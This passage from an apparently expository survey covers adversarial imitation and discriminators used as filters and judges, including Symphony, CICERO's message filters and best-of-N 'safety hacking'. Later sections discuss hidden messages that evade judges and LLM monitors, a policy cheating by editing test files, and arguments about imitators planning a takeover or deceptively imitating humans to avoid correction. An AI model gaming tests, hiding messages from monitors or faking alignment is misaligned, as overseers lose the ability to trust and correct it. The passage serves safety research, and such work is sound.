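Engineers who want a filter would probably do better to freeze the policy and train a new discriminator on its samples. They can also add examples of the faults they want to catch, as CICERO's developers did for their game-playing system.

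### Symphony: pruning simulated futures

A filter can select whole stretches of behaviour instead of single actions. *Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022), from the self-driving car company Waymo, uses this approach to make simulated road users behave more like real ones. The simulator runs 16 versions of the same scene in parallel. At every step, a discriminator scores the realism of each car that the learned policy controls. Every two seconds, the program takes the score from each car's least realistic moment, adds up these scores within each version and deletes the eight versions with the worst totals. It then duplicates the remaining eight and continues.

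The table gives results for ten-second runs on Waymo's own data. The adversarial policy comes from a variant of GAIL that passes gradients through the simulator. The last column compares how sharply the simulated and recorded cars turned at junctions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence in thousandths. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Runs with a collision, % | Time off the road, % | Difference in turns |
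|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 16.65 | 2.16 | 2.82 |
| Cloning, pruning | 1.84 | 0.35 | 5.28 |
| Cloning, pruning and goals | 1.80 | 0.34 | 1.24 |
| Adversarial | 5.34 | 0.83 | 1.88 |
| Adversarial, pruning | 2.97 | 0.72 | 4.14 |
| Adversarial, pruning and goals | 2.40 | 0.70 | 2.35 |
| Recordings played back | 0.99 | 0.40 | n/a |

Pruning cut the cloned policy's collisions by 89%. Some of this gain came from using the pruned runs as extra training data for the policy. The recordings also contain a few apparent collisions, partly because of errors in detecting distant objects.

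Pruning reduced diversity. After four rounds, all 16 versions may descend from a single original, and manoeuvres that are easy to simulate are kept more often. The pruned cloning policy made too few right turns. To correct this, Igl and colleagues had a separate model choose each car's route at the start. All versions of a scene share those routes, so pruning can't select the easier ones. This only partly fixed the problem on Waymo's public data. Pruning raised the difference in turns from 1.32 to 5.84, and choosing routes in advance lowered it to 2.82.

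Symphony runs in simulation, so it can discard a future after two cars have crashed in it. A real car would have to prune predicted futures instead, and the filter would be only as reliable as those predictions.

### Later driving systems

The more recent driving work mostly uses resemblance to humans as a training signal, while the filters that run in the car score expected results.

Guo and colleagues' discriminator belongs to the first group. They found that an ordinary discriminator can give a well-driven car a low score because two nearby cars have collided, which rarely happens in the recordings. A filter with this fault would block good actions because of other drivers' mistakes. Their version scores each car separately against the road and against each neighbour, so it gets no information about how the neighbours interact. It scored 0.7864 on Waymo's 2025 realism benchmark, ahead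 of the next entry's 0.7858.

The method in *RLFTSim* (2026) scored 0.7857 on the same benchmark without a discriminator. It trains the policy directly on Waymo's realism measure, which compares simulated and recorded driving on features such as speed, distance to other cars and distance to the edge of the road. A discriminator seems to offer little advantage here over a carefully designed statistic, at least when that same statistic is used for scoring.

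*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that filters paths at run time. One model proposes possible paths, and another, which the paper calls a discriminator, ranks them. The system had 56% fewer collisions than strong planners that only generate paths. But the ranking model learned from the outcomes of simulated driving, not by distinguishing human paths from generated ones. The result therefore supports ranking proposals at run time but provides little evidence about whether resemblance to human driving is a good criterion. Gao and colleagues also kept training the model that proposes the paths, so the ranking doesn't account for all of the improvement.

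*DriveTTO* (2026) leaves the planner frozen and searches for better paths near its proposals. Two frozen scoring models compare these candidates with the car's existing plan, and a candidate must score better than that plan to replace it.

A filter that scores actions by their expected results can easily favour doing nothing if it mostly checks for danger, because a parked car rarely hits anything. In *Driving on Memory* (2026), a planner proposed 64 paths and scored each for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Two versions of the system that worked without a camera often chose to stand still and never set off. Selecting by progress alone raised the driving score from 26.6 to 34.7 for one and from 0.5 to 11.6 for the other, but it didn't help the version with cameras.

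### CICERO's message filters

Text filters have a similar bias towards bland messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes CICERO, which was built at Meta to play a board game in which seven players negotiate in private before they move. A language model wrote CICERO's messages, about 128 per game, and CICERO could lose an ally over a single nonsensical one.

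CICERO's main filter consisted of 16 classifiers that learned to tell human messages from corrupted ones. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they corrupted messages by swapping the names of places and countries, or by deleting recent messages from the conversation so that the reply no longer made sense. They also masked half of a message's words and had a weaker model with no information about the game fill the gaps. Extra classifiers focused on wrong numbers and misplaced negations. All of these classifiers are discriminators, but they were trained mostly on artificial mistakes instead of the policy's own samples, so they learned to detect specific faults rather than every difference between CICERO and a human.

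CICERO rejected a message if any classifier's score exceeded its threshold. Experts labelled 1,448 messages and judged 348 of them to be nonsense. The filter caught 90.2% of the nonsense and rejected 63.2% of all the messages. These figures imply that it also rejected about 55% of the sensible messages, and that roughly two in three rejections were mistaken. Nonsense fell from 24% of the proposed messages to about 6% of those that passed.

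Brown and colleagues had chosen the thresholds using those same messages. Bakhtin and colleagues report that the filter caught 83% of the nonsense in a separate set of 362 messages.

This many false rejections were acceptable because generating another message took only some computing time. CICERO needed 2.72 proposals per accepted message on the labelled set, and in live games the filter rejected 53% of proposals. The filter had only a small bias towards messages like "ok", which Bakhtin and colleagues had worried it would favour because they are hardly ever wrong. Filtering shortened the median message by 7.3% overall, and by 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters.

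It is less clear how much the filters helped CICERO win. In simulated games against six agents that imitated humans, it averaged 35.8% of the points without the nonsense filters and 32.0% with them. Brown and colleagues explain that these opponents responded to the number of messages and hardly at all to their content, so removing messages could only hurt CICERO's score. Human players would presumably have reacted worse to nonsense, but CICERO's games against them included no comparison without the filters.

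### When harmful actions are rare

Nearly a quarter of the messages in CICERO's labelled set were nonsense. Harmful actions are usually much rarer, and when they are, most of the actions that even an accurate filter rejects are harmless.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a car's proposed actions is harmful, and the filter blocks 99% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 proposals:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
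|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 1,998 | 2,097 |
| Passed | 1 | 97,902 | 97,903 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

About 95% of the blocked actions are harmless. The filter is still very useful, since it cuts the harmful share of the actions carried out from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 98,000. But at ten decisions a second, it would block a harmless action about every five seconds and let a harmful action through about every three hours. A car that braked hard at each rejection would be unusable and probably dangerous, and choosing a better response is especially difficult in an unfamiliar situation. The false-rejection rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% for even half of the rejections to be correct.

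Another of CICERO's filters shows the same effect with real data. It checked whether a message contradicted CICERO's planned moves. Only 20 of 1,013 labelled messages did. The filter rejected about 13 of these (65%) and about 238 of the others (24%), so again about 95% of its rejections were false. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed the filter's choices in five games didn't mind the false rejections, because most of the consistent messages it removed were vague filler.

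These calculations also require error rates for harm, which a discriminator's training doesn't provide. Engineers would need a separate collection of harmful actions to measure how many the discriminator blocks.

### Picking the best survivor

So far, the car has carried out whichever action passed the filter. Designers often also want an action with a high reward, so they have the policy propose many actions, discard those that fail, and choose the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. This method is called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of proposals.

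With the same filter, each proposal has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful and passing anyway. Suppose harmful actions score highest on reward, as they might if the reward were a short journey time and the harmful actions were reckless overtaking. Then a single harmful survivor among 100 proposals is enough for the car to choose it. The probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100 ≈ 0.001.

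So the harmful share is back to 1 in 1,000, the same as with no filter and no selection. With 1,000 proposals, it would be about 1 in 100. If reward were unrelated to harm, choosing the best survivor would leave the share at about 1 in 98,000 for any number of proposals.

CICERO used a milder form of selection to filter messages by strategic value. If the estimated values of eight candidate messages differed enough, it discarded the lowest three and chose at random from the rest. This raised each remaining message's chance of selection from one in eight to one in five, so the step could increase the share of any kind of bad message by a factor of at most 1.6. When experts compared a selected message with a discarded one and had a preference, they preferred the selected message 62% of the time.

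Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse the general case. They use the term "safety hacking" for choosing an output that passes a learned safety check but is actually unsafe. For any reward level t, let a be the chance that a proposal is safe, passes the check and scores above t, and let b be the same chance for an unsafe proposal. Then

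probability of an unsafe choice ≥ (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N.

The right-hand side is the probability that no safe survivor scores above t and at least one unsafe survivor does. If t is the highest score that any safe action can get, a is zero and the formula reduces to the calculation for the car. In that case, if b is 0.01, the probability of an unsafe choice is at least 63% for 100 proposals and 99% for 500.

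Unsafe outputs can be chosen more often than safe ones even if most of them score lower, as long as they are more common at the very top of the reward scale. In Wachi and colleagues' toy example, 39% of proposals are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the remaining 60%. Safe proposals have an average estimated reward of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Unsafe ones average 0.2, but their estimates are much noisier, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Among proposals that pass with an estimated reward above 2.0, unsafe ones are almost a million times as common as safe ones. With one proposal, 2.3% of the outputs that passed were unsafe. With 8,192 proposals, 99.96% of the chosen outputs were unsafe, and the average true reward had fallen from 0.79 to 0.20.

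Wachi and colleagues prove that, however small the average errors of the filter and the reward model are, a large enough N can still make an unsafe choice almost certain.

### Tests on language models

The effect was much milder in Wachi and colleagues' experiments with language models. They took 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests and generated 256 answers to each with a 7-billion-parameter model. Llama Guard, a harm classifier, filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. The share of chosen answers that a different classifier labelled unsafe rose from 9.1% with one answer per prompt to 13.4% with 256.

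A larger N gives both safe and unsafe answers more chances to pass. The extra chances for unsafe answers could in principle increase the unsafe share, but cases where only unsafe answers passed became less common as N grew. At 256 answers, they made up 1.6 percentage points of the total. In nearly all the other failures, a safe answer was available but an unsafe one got a higher reward.

Replacing Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, reversed the trend. The answers and the filter's decisions were the same, but the unsafe share fell to 6.8% at 256 answers. Selection can therefore lower the unsafe share as well as raise it, depending on whether the reward model tends to prefer safe answers. Designers can't tell which will happen from the filter's accuracy alone.

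Wachi and colleagues also tested a way to limit the damage, using the same chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used in training. Let κ be the unsafe share among everything that passes the filter. If the final choices have chi-squared divergence χ² from a random choice among the survivors, the unsafe share is at most

κ + √(χ² × κ × (1 − κ)),

regardless of N. For the car, κ is about 0.00001, so even with χ² held to 1 the bound is about 0.3%, or 300 times the share without selection. Limiting the divergence also gives up some of the benefit of a good reward model. With Skywork, the limited version chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-N.

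The theory assumes that the proposals are independent and pass through the filter once. It doesn't cover a search like Symphony's, in which the scores determine which futures continue and so affect all later proposals. Wachi and colleagues suspect that repeatedly steering towards high scores would exploit a filter's mistakes more strongly, but they haven't tested this.

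## How should work be divided between the policy and its judge?

Pairing a policy with a judge makes most sense if bad behaviour is easier to recognise than good behaviour is to produce. This is clearly true of some tasks, such as Sudoku, the example used in *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an Arbital article on AI alignment. Suppose the human demonstrator always solves the puzzle and the policy can't. A judge can spot the policy's wrong answer by checking nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes for repeated digits, even if it couldn't have solved the puzzle itself.

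A judge has this advantage only when the differences it should check for are known. If the policy could differ from the demonstrator in any of a vast number of ways, the policy's task is easier than the judge's.

### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, based a training scheme on the hope that judging behaviour is easier than producing it. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a post on his AI control blog, describes three participants: Hugh, a human who supplies the reference behaviour; Arthur, the policy; and Eva, the discriminator. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, and Eva guesses which attempt is whose.

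In ordinary adversarial imitation, the demonstrator acts naturally and only the policy adapts. Here the demonstrator, Hugh, adapts too. He must always complete the task, but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur, the policy. Arthur has no information about the task's purpose and only tries to pass for Hugh.

Suppose the task is to join a busy roundabout. Hugh usually catches another driver's eye and pulls out when that driver waves. Arthur can't interpret a wave, but it reacts fast enough to use gaps too short for any human. If long gaps sometimes appear, Hugh can wait for one, and Arthur can learn to do the same. If long gaps never appear, both can still join, but neither can copy the other's method.

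Christiano uses "intersection" to mean the abilities that Hugh and Arthur can both exercise in the same way. The intersection can be much smaller than what either can do alone. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, it includes no way of moving.

The exact definition depends on Eva. Suppose Eva sorts the ways of completing a task into a set H, which it attributes to Hugh, and a set A, which it attributes to Arthur. The task is within the intersection if, for every sorting Eva can learn, Hugh can learn a method in A, Arthur can learn a method in H, or both.

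This definition describes what the training can achieve. Suppose training has stalled and Arthur still fails. Hugh always succeeds, so Eva can tell him from Arthur if, as Christiano assumes, she can distinguish success from failure. Hugh can't have found a successful method in A, or he would have used it to confuse Eva, and Arthur can't have found one in H. The task was therefore outside the intersection of A and H. To go further, Christiano would use the trained system to help train a stronger one, but he is less confident that this would work.

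Arthur and Eva are rewarded only for the guessing game, so training doesn't push either of them towards any particular effect on the world. Hugh does all the planning for the task.

Christiano also suggests using Eva as a filter, with the system rejecting any action that Eva attributes to Arthur. Hugh would almost never do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise catastrophic consequences, a catastrophic action is strong evidence that Arthur chose it. If Arthur would take some disastrous action once in 1,000 decisions and Hugh once in a billion, an ideal Eva would put the probability that Hugh chose it at about one in a million.

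The filter matters because the payoffs alone only weakly deter rare disasters. Arthur gets 1 for fooling Eva and −1 for failing. If it otherwise matches Hugh and averages 0, a disaster in one decision in 1,000 lowers that average by only 0.001. But the filter works only if Eva recognises the disaster, which it may never have encountered in training.

The scheme also takes a lot of human time. Once Arthur is in use, Christiano would let it make most decisions alone and occasionally pause it before an action takes effect. Hugh would then choose an action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva would guess which action was Hugh's. To pass for Arthur, Hugh has to understand what Eva looks for, so Eva must either explain its judgements or give him enough feedback to learn by trial and error.

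### A judge with more computing power

Christiano notes that experiments with adversarial training suggest keeping Eva and Arthur roughly equal in strength. In *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Houshalter (2016) instead proposes giving the judge much more computing power, so that the imitator can't gain a slight advantage and use it to manipulate the judge.

Houshalter's imitator looks for a solution with a better than 50% chance of acceptance, rather than the best one, and tries to make it look like a human's work. The judge estimates the probability that a human produced the solution, assuming it is correct, so the imitator isn't penalised for solving a hard problem.

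An analogy in the comments explains why a stronger judge might do well. In it, humans have to decide whether a chimpanzee or a human impostor made a tool. They can reject a steel spear immediately. They can also reject a stone tied neatly to a stick after a closer look, because chimpanzees don't make cord or tie knots. They would accept a stick with a roughly sharpened end, and they can make all of these judgments without simulating a chimpanzee's brain.

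Christiano replied that the proposal was adversarial training with an unnecessary extra goal. If the judge compares the imitator only with humans who solved the problem, the imitator already has to solve it to pass. If humans hardly ever solve it, the method won't produce a good answer anyway. Christiano's main worry was that AI systems do tasks in inhuman ways, so imitating a human may be harder than doing the task.

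Another commenter asked how the judge would have classified AlphaGo, the program that beat a professional Go player, if an AI had submitted it a year earlier. Humans could evidently build it, but nobody had yet. Houshalter answered that published research already pointed toward such a program. This may be true of AlphaGo, but a judge that has to estimate what humans could have done is doing more than comparing samples.

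### Hidden differences

Giving the judge more computing power may not help it detect differences that the policy conceals. In Arbital's example, humans produce photographs of cat drawings, and the policy produces similar photographs that also contain hidden messages. A judge that can't detect the messages can't tell the two sets of photographs apart. One reply to Houshalter argued that hiding a message can be so much easier than finding it that the judge would need exponentially more computing power. Houshalter thought the scenario very unlikely, partly because somebody outside would have to be looking for the message.

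Christiano drew a more general lesson, which doesn't depend on messages. A policy can alter a distribution in an important way with a single change, but to rule out such changes, a judge has to consider every one that would matter. Suppose each piece of behaviour has 100 yes-or-no features, and the policy differs from the demonstrator only in how ten of them occur together. If smaller groups of features look normal, a judge with no hint about which ten to check may have to search a large share of the roughly 17 trillion possible groups of ten.

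This is a worst case. Most differences probably leave partial traces that a judge can learn from. For example, a car that brakes late in one rare combination of rain, slope and traffic might also brake slightly late in ordinary rain. But a judge's failure to find a difference is still weak evidence that none exists.

Much depends on whether the policy gains anything from the difference. Christiano doubted that the objection mattered for a policy trained purely to imitate successful humans, because it gets no reward for covertly adding anything. A policy that also pursues another reward, as in Houshalter's proposal, could gain from doing so. Even for a pure imitator, Christiano saw some reason to worry about behaviour that training neither rewards nor penalises.

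Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues identify a further obstacle in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. The classical methods for detecting hidden messages require the distribution of ordinary, message-free signals, which nobody can know for a language model's reasoning. The paper instead proposes comparing how useful a text is to those who can decode its hidden message and to those who can't.

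Another option is to drop the judge. Arbital's article describes "retrodiction", in which the imitator must output a distribution over answers and is scored by the log-probability it gave the human's actual answer. This penalises hidden messages without anyone having to detect them, because any probability the imitator assigns to photographs that contain them is taken from the plain photographs that humans produce. Assigning 10% to photographs with hidden messages lowers its score by about 0.11 nats per photograph.

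But retrodiction loses the advantage in the Sudoku example. A low score can mean that the imitator can't solve the puzzle or that it is imitating a very unpredictable human as well as possible, and designers can't easily tell which. An imitator that can efficiently produce human-like answers also may not be able to state their probabilities efficiently.

### Letting the judge see inside

Giving the judge access to the policy's workings would be a more direct remedy for hidden differences, but it would make the judge's job trivial. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Generative adversarial models, informed by arguments*, explains that a judge with a record of the policy's computation can check whether the record leads to the answer. If it does, the policy almost certainly wrote the answer. The judge would be right however good the imitation was, so the policy would have nothing to learn from. Without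 the record, the judge misses whatever doesn't show in the answer, such as plagiarism from a source it has never encountered.

Language-model researchers face the same choice. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to fix bugs in programs, with human programmers' fixes as the reference. The policy reasons in writing before it answers, but the human fixes came without reasoning, so any reasoning would have shown the discriminator which fixes were the policy's. Damani and colleagues therefore removed the reasoning before passing the program to the discriminator.

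*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) could use a judge of reasoning because the demonstrator was a language model whose reasoning was available. The policy was given an answer and wrote reasoning that would lead to it, so the judge assessed only whether the reasoning looked genuine. Another language model then rated each text's likelihood of being genuine from 0 to 1. Real reasoning averaged 0.66 and the policy's averaged 0.68. When the judge picked the best of four attempts, the policy's average rose to 0.82, well above the average for real reasoning.

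Taylor's proposal is meant to give the judge useful information about the policy's workings without revealing who wrote the answer. It adds an adviser and a misinformer, which both have access to the policy's internal state and are told who wrote the answer. The adviser's goal is to get the judge to guess correctly, and the misinformer's is to get it to guess wrong. The judge interacts with both but isn't told which is which.

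If the policy has plagiarised where a human wouldn't, the adviser can report the copied passage and its source. The judge can check the report, so it doesn't matter that it might have come from the misinformer.

But the adviser could also show the judge the policy's full computation whenever the policy wrote the answer. To keep the judge uncertain, the misinformer would have to invent an equally plausible computation for answers the human wrote. It can do so only if the policy's computation is "reversible", meaning that one can work back from an answer to random choices that might have produced it.

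If the policy picks a route at random and drives it, the choice is obvious from the route, so the misinformer can easily write a matching record for a human's drive. But if the policy picks two large prime numbers and reports only their product, recovering the primes is far harder than multiplying them, so the misinformer can't produce a matching record when a human reports such a product. The judge would then identify the policy every time, and training would push the policy away from computations like this, including harmless ones.

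Taylor was unsure whether the proposal differed substantially from variational autoencoders, an existing type of generative model with a similar restriction. The post does not describe any experiments.

### How strong the judge should be

Most of the evidence about the relative strength of policy and judge comes from ordinary training, where the judge has no access to the policy's workings. In that setting, a judge can be too accurate to be useful. Suppose careful drivers take a bend at 40 to 45 km/h, and the policy takes it at 60 to 65. The ranges don't overlap, so an ideal discriminator gives D = 0 at every speed the policy uses. Slowing from 65 to 60 is an improvement, but it doesn't increase the policy's reward. It would with a less exact discriminator, whose D falls gradually from 45 to 65.

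*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) lists this "perfect discrimination" among the causes of poor results in adversarial imitation. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) similarly argues that a discriminator that is too flexible overfits unless there are extremely many samples, while one that is too simple can't tell the distributions apart. It proves that efficient learning is impossible if the discriminator can be any bounded function.

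The GAD experiments, in which a small student language model learned from GPT-5-Chat's answers, show that either the student or the discriminator can start too weak. Ye and colleagues normally warmed up both models before adversarial training. With both warm-ups, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 on the main test and 50.0 on the other tests. Without its own warm-up, the student scored 49.7 on both, probably because the discriminator could easily identify its early answers. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up did more harm, lowering the student's score on the other tests to 47.7.

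Researchers limit a strong judge in several ways. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2018) restricts how much information about each observation the discriminator can use, which lowers its accuracy and keeps its feedback informative. With this restriction, policies learned skills, such as running, directly from video, and did so substantially better than with earlier adversarial methods. Damani and colleagues update their discriminator only when its accuracy on the policy's latest answers falls below 80%. During the judge's initial training, Wang stops training it on a pair of texts once the probability it assigns to the real text being genuine is at least 0.2 higher than the probability it assigns to the other.

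Advice about the judge's size is less consistent. *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) recommends a judge about twice as large as the policy. Wang first tried a judge smaller than the policy and reports that it failed within a few hundred steps. It had learned shortcuts, so it still scored well on new pairs of texts but gave the policy nothing to learn from. Wang gives no figures for this failure and afterwards used a judge at least as large as the policy.

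Yet *TAD* reports success with a judge roughly 100,000 times smaller than its policy. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, controlled a simulated robot arm from images and instructions. The judge, a discriminator with about 68,000 parameters, received only the positions of eight joints. Training raised the policy's success rate at putting objects on a plate from 26.2% to 76.6%, compared with 93.8% for the teacher. Such a small judge may have been enough because eight numbers offer far fewer shortcuts than a long text does.

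Earlier attempts in the same project had failed, but probably not because the discriminator was too strong. In one attempt, the discriminator's accuracy reached 99.8% and the policy's success rate stayed at 25.4%. Weaker training lowered the discriminator's accuracy to 70–80%, but the success rate was still only about 26%. Changing the discriminator's inputs and reward formula didn't help either. The success rate rose to 68.8% when the policy's learning rate was 25 times higher and the discriminator's design was unchanged.

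A method that used the teacher's action probabilities instead of a discriminator had also barely improved the policy at the low learning rate, reaching 28.1%. So the policy seems to have been changing too slowly to benefit from any judge. The runs differed in other settings too, so the learning rate's exact contribution is uncertain.

The Klask robot also played badly, although its discriminator's accuracy seemed well balanced. The feature the discriminator had learned, the distance between peg and ball, matched a term that engineers had written into the demonstrator's reward. Sohm and colleagues suggest that a discriminator can help designers find such terms even when it is a poor reward itself.

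### Simple classifiers against human judges

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, last revised in September 2025) offers some support for the hope that recognition is easy. The researchers collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 people and ten AI judges decided whether a human or a machine had produced an answer. The researchers call these tests "Turing-like" because in most of them the judge assessed a fixed answer and couldn't ask questions.

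The main AI judges were support vector machines, simple classifiers that received numerical representations of the answers. The table gives the percentage of human and machine answers that each kind of judge identified correctly.

| Task | People, human answers | People, machine answers | Classifier, human answers | Classifier, machine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing an image | 67 | 46 | 72 | 83 |
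| Conversation | 66 | 47 | 65 | 67 |
| Naming objects in an image | 53 | 63 | 90 | 72 |
| Eye movements over an image | 63 | 50 | 79 | 80 |

The classifier for image descriptions never received the images, and the one for conversations received only single sentences. A classifier also beat people at judging word associations, but people were better at judging which colour someone would call dominant in an image.

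Some of the classifiers' lead came from practice, because they had trained on many labelled answers while most of the people had no training. When Zhang and colleagues gave both the same small number of practice trials, people did better than the classifiers on image descriptions and colours, and the two did about equally well on conversation. The classifiers still did better on the other three tasks.

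They were also less accurate on answers from an AI model that was not in their training data. They still beat people on image descriptions and word associations, but did slightly worse on conversation.

People did much better when they could ask questions. In live conversations with one human and GPT-3.5, they identified the machine every time, partly because its replies revealed what it was, for instance when a refusal stated that it was an AI. They made mistakes with a Llama model without safeguards, but their accuracy rose with the number of exchanges. A judge that can choose the situations in which it tests the policy may therefore be much stronger than one that only receives samples.

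People and classifiers seem to use different clues. The chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest model for people to identify in conversation but the easiest for the classifier, which is an argument for using both kinds of judge.

The study is weaker evidence about adversarial training, because none of the 37 models had trained against the classifiers. A policy trained against them would learn to remove the clues they relied on. The classifiers also identified only the source of an answer, which is a different task from recognising a bad one.

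### Leaving correctness to a program

The Sudoku judge succeeds because it checks the rules. A discriminator trained on samples may never learn to do that, as Damani and colleagues found with bug fixes. When they trained their policy on the discriminator's reward alone, it learned to make small edits like a human programmer's, but its fixes were no more likely to work. They conclude that edit size is easy to learn from examples, while correctness is only implicit in them.

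A program that runs tests checked correctness, and the discriminator scored style. The reward was the discriminator's score, D, if the fix passed the tests and 0 if it didn't. Training with this reward raised the share of working fixes from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the tests alone. The edits also stayed small, whereas the policy trained on the tests alone tended to rewrite whole programs. The discriminator was trained only on fixes that had passed the tests, so it couldn't identify the policy's fixes just by recognising broken code.

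Multiplying the test result by the discriminator's score, D, has an advantage over adding them when the tests are flawed. Suppose a policy passes 20% of the time when it attempts a problem honestly and always passes when it cheats. Let D be 0.5 for honest attempts and 0.01 for cheating. If the reward is the sum, honest attempts receive an average reward of 0.7 and cheating receives 1.01. If the reward is the product, honest attempts average 0.1 and cheating receives 0.01.

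Damani and colleagues tested this on a version of the Countdown arithmetic game in which the policy could pass by altering the test file. Policies trained on the flawed tests alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty for departing from a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. With the product reward, cheating fell to 1% and the share of problems truly solved rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating rose for a while early in training, then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it.

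The demonstrations in this test came from another language model, o4-mini, and about 10% of them contained the same cheat. A policy that matched them exactly would have cheated about 10% of the time, so faithful imitation alone can't explain the low rate of cheating.

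## Does matching human behaviour rule out harmful actions?

A perfect imitator copies its demonstrator's faults, as o4-mini's cheating shows, but it also avoids anything the demonstrator would never do. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would then accept its extinction. A policy that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell from a human. An advanced imitator should imitate humans well, so Cohen and Hutter conclude that it very probably wouldn't do this.

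They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they do consider an extinction risk. Such an agent might fully understand what its designers want, but it is trained to choose actions that increase its reward, and taking control could do that. An imitator is trained to match what a human would do next, and taking control doesn't help it do so.

This argument is convincing if the policy behaves like a human wherever engineers use it. Most of the dispute is about whether training produces such a policy, and how anyone would know.

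A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that no human has ever been able to take over the world, so there is no evidence of what people with that ability would do. A defender replied that humans usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would too, and that hardly anyone would want human extinction. This is a fair answer about extinction but less reassuring about tyranny, since plenty of people have taken as much power as they could get.

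Cohen and Hutter are also writing about supervised learning, such as behaviour cloning, whereas adversarial imitation rewards the policy for a high score from the discriminator. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers maximising a resemblance score a sensible fallback when a system can't match a human exactly, but he worries about the problems maximisation can bring. A policy capable of long-term planning might find it easier to interfere with the discriminator than to behave like a human. If training fully succeeds, supervised learning and adversarial imitation give the same policy, so the safety argument applies to both, but it doesn't cover a capable policy that is still learning through adversarial imitation.

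### Would a discriminator notice a takeover?

One commenter in a forum discussion argued that a discriminator could identify harmful actions even if no training example showed them. Suppose the human demonstrator could take over an AI lab by force but never does so in the recordings. A discriminator shouldn't need to be very sophisticated to learn that this person probably wouldn't do it in a new situation either. It could then identify an imitator that did.

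The reply assumes that the discriminator stays accurate on behaviour unlike anything in its training data. The commenter thought this would be easy if the takeover involved something as obvious as weapons, but harder if it was subtle. For subtle plans, the commenter wanted a discriminator that is at least as capable as the policy and has access to the policy's internal state. But Taylor found that such access also tends to reveal who produced each sample.

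David Krueger, an AI researcher, replied that imitation good enough to fool an ideal discriminator might eventually be possible. He was concerned about the imperfect systems that people might build in the coming decades.

### Krueger's objection

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues in three steps:

1. A flexible model that favours simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them. That process involves planning.
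2. The approximation won't be exact.
3. The policy may therefore plan towards slightly wrong aims, and it could be dangerous because control and resources are useful for almost any aim.

A policy might learn to plan as humans do without learning any limits on how far ahead they plan or how much of something they want. Careful drivers plan roughly as far as the end of the journey. A policy that planned years ahead could choose the same steering commands as those drivers in nearly every recording.

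Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator may need to simulate human planning, which they describe as a bit lazy but pretty good. Step 3 is much less certain, and Krueger himself concedes that the mistakes may be harmless. He also suggests that designers could restrict the model so it can't learn to plan.

Cohen and Hutter restate the objection in a stronger form, in which an imitator might settle on optimal planning because "do X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a human would". The optimal way to do X may include taking control of humanity to make sure X gets done. They reply that no human has ever behaved optimally in that sense, and that even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from someone who takes over the world to make sure the paper is good.

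Humans may act optimally in a few contexts. A model that fitted all the data would then have to describe people as human planners in most contexts and optimal planners in those few, which is more complicated than describing them as human planners throughout. This reply wouldn't apply to a data set containing only optimal actions, but it's unclear how anyone could compile one, because people generally can't tell which actions are optimal.

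Cohen and Hutter also consider the case where the learned process is only a small change away from the right one. Training scores a model on how well it fits the data, not on how similar it is to a model that fits better. They expect an advanced learning algorithm to find the small change and make it.

These replies work well against a planner whose faults affect its behaviour in the training data. Krueger's example of a missing limit is harder to dismiss, because the limit might make no difference in that data. Whether it does depends largely on how varied the demonstrations are. Someone who planned for the distant future without limit would probably never waste an afternoon, so recordings of people's whole lives would be strong evidence against that model, but recordings of short car journeys might not be.

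In a later discussion, Krueger suggested that neural networks often learn a general rule first and its exceptions afterwards. A policy might therefore learn to plan before it learns to plan like a human, and be dangerous in between. Even if training eventually corrects the fault, the policy could cause harm before then, particularly in adversarial imitation, where it acts throughout training. Practising in a simulator would reduce the risk.

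A policy could also contain a planner with its own aims that imitates humans during training only to avoid correction. A discriminator could not detect such a planner from its behaviour in training. Cohen and Hutter, responding to Hubinger and colleagues, doubt that one would arise. The planner would need to believe that it will still exist after the next training update, and predicting humans doesn't require that belief. It would also contribute nothing during training except to approve the output of the part that imitates humans. They argue that this job is trivial, so training should replace the planner with something more useful.

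They admit that this last point isn't decisive and depends on the network's design. Their point about beliefs also seems weaker for language models, whose training text includes many descriptions of how people train language models.

### What a limit on the density ratio guarantees

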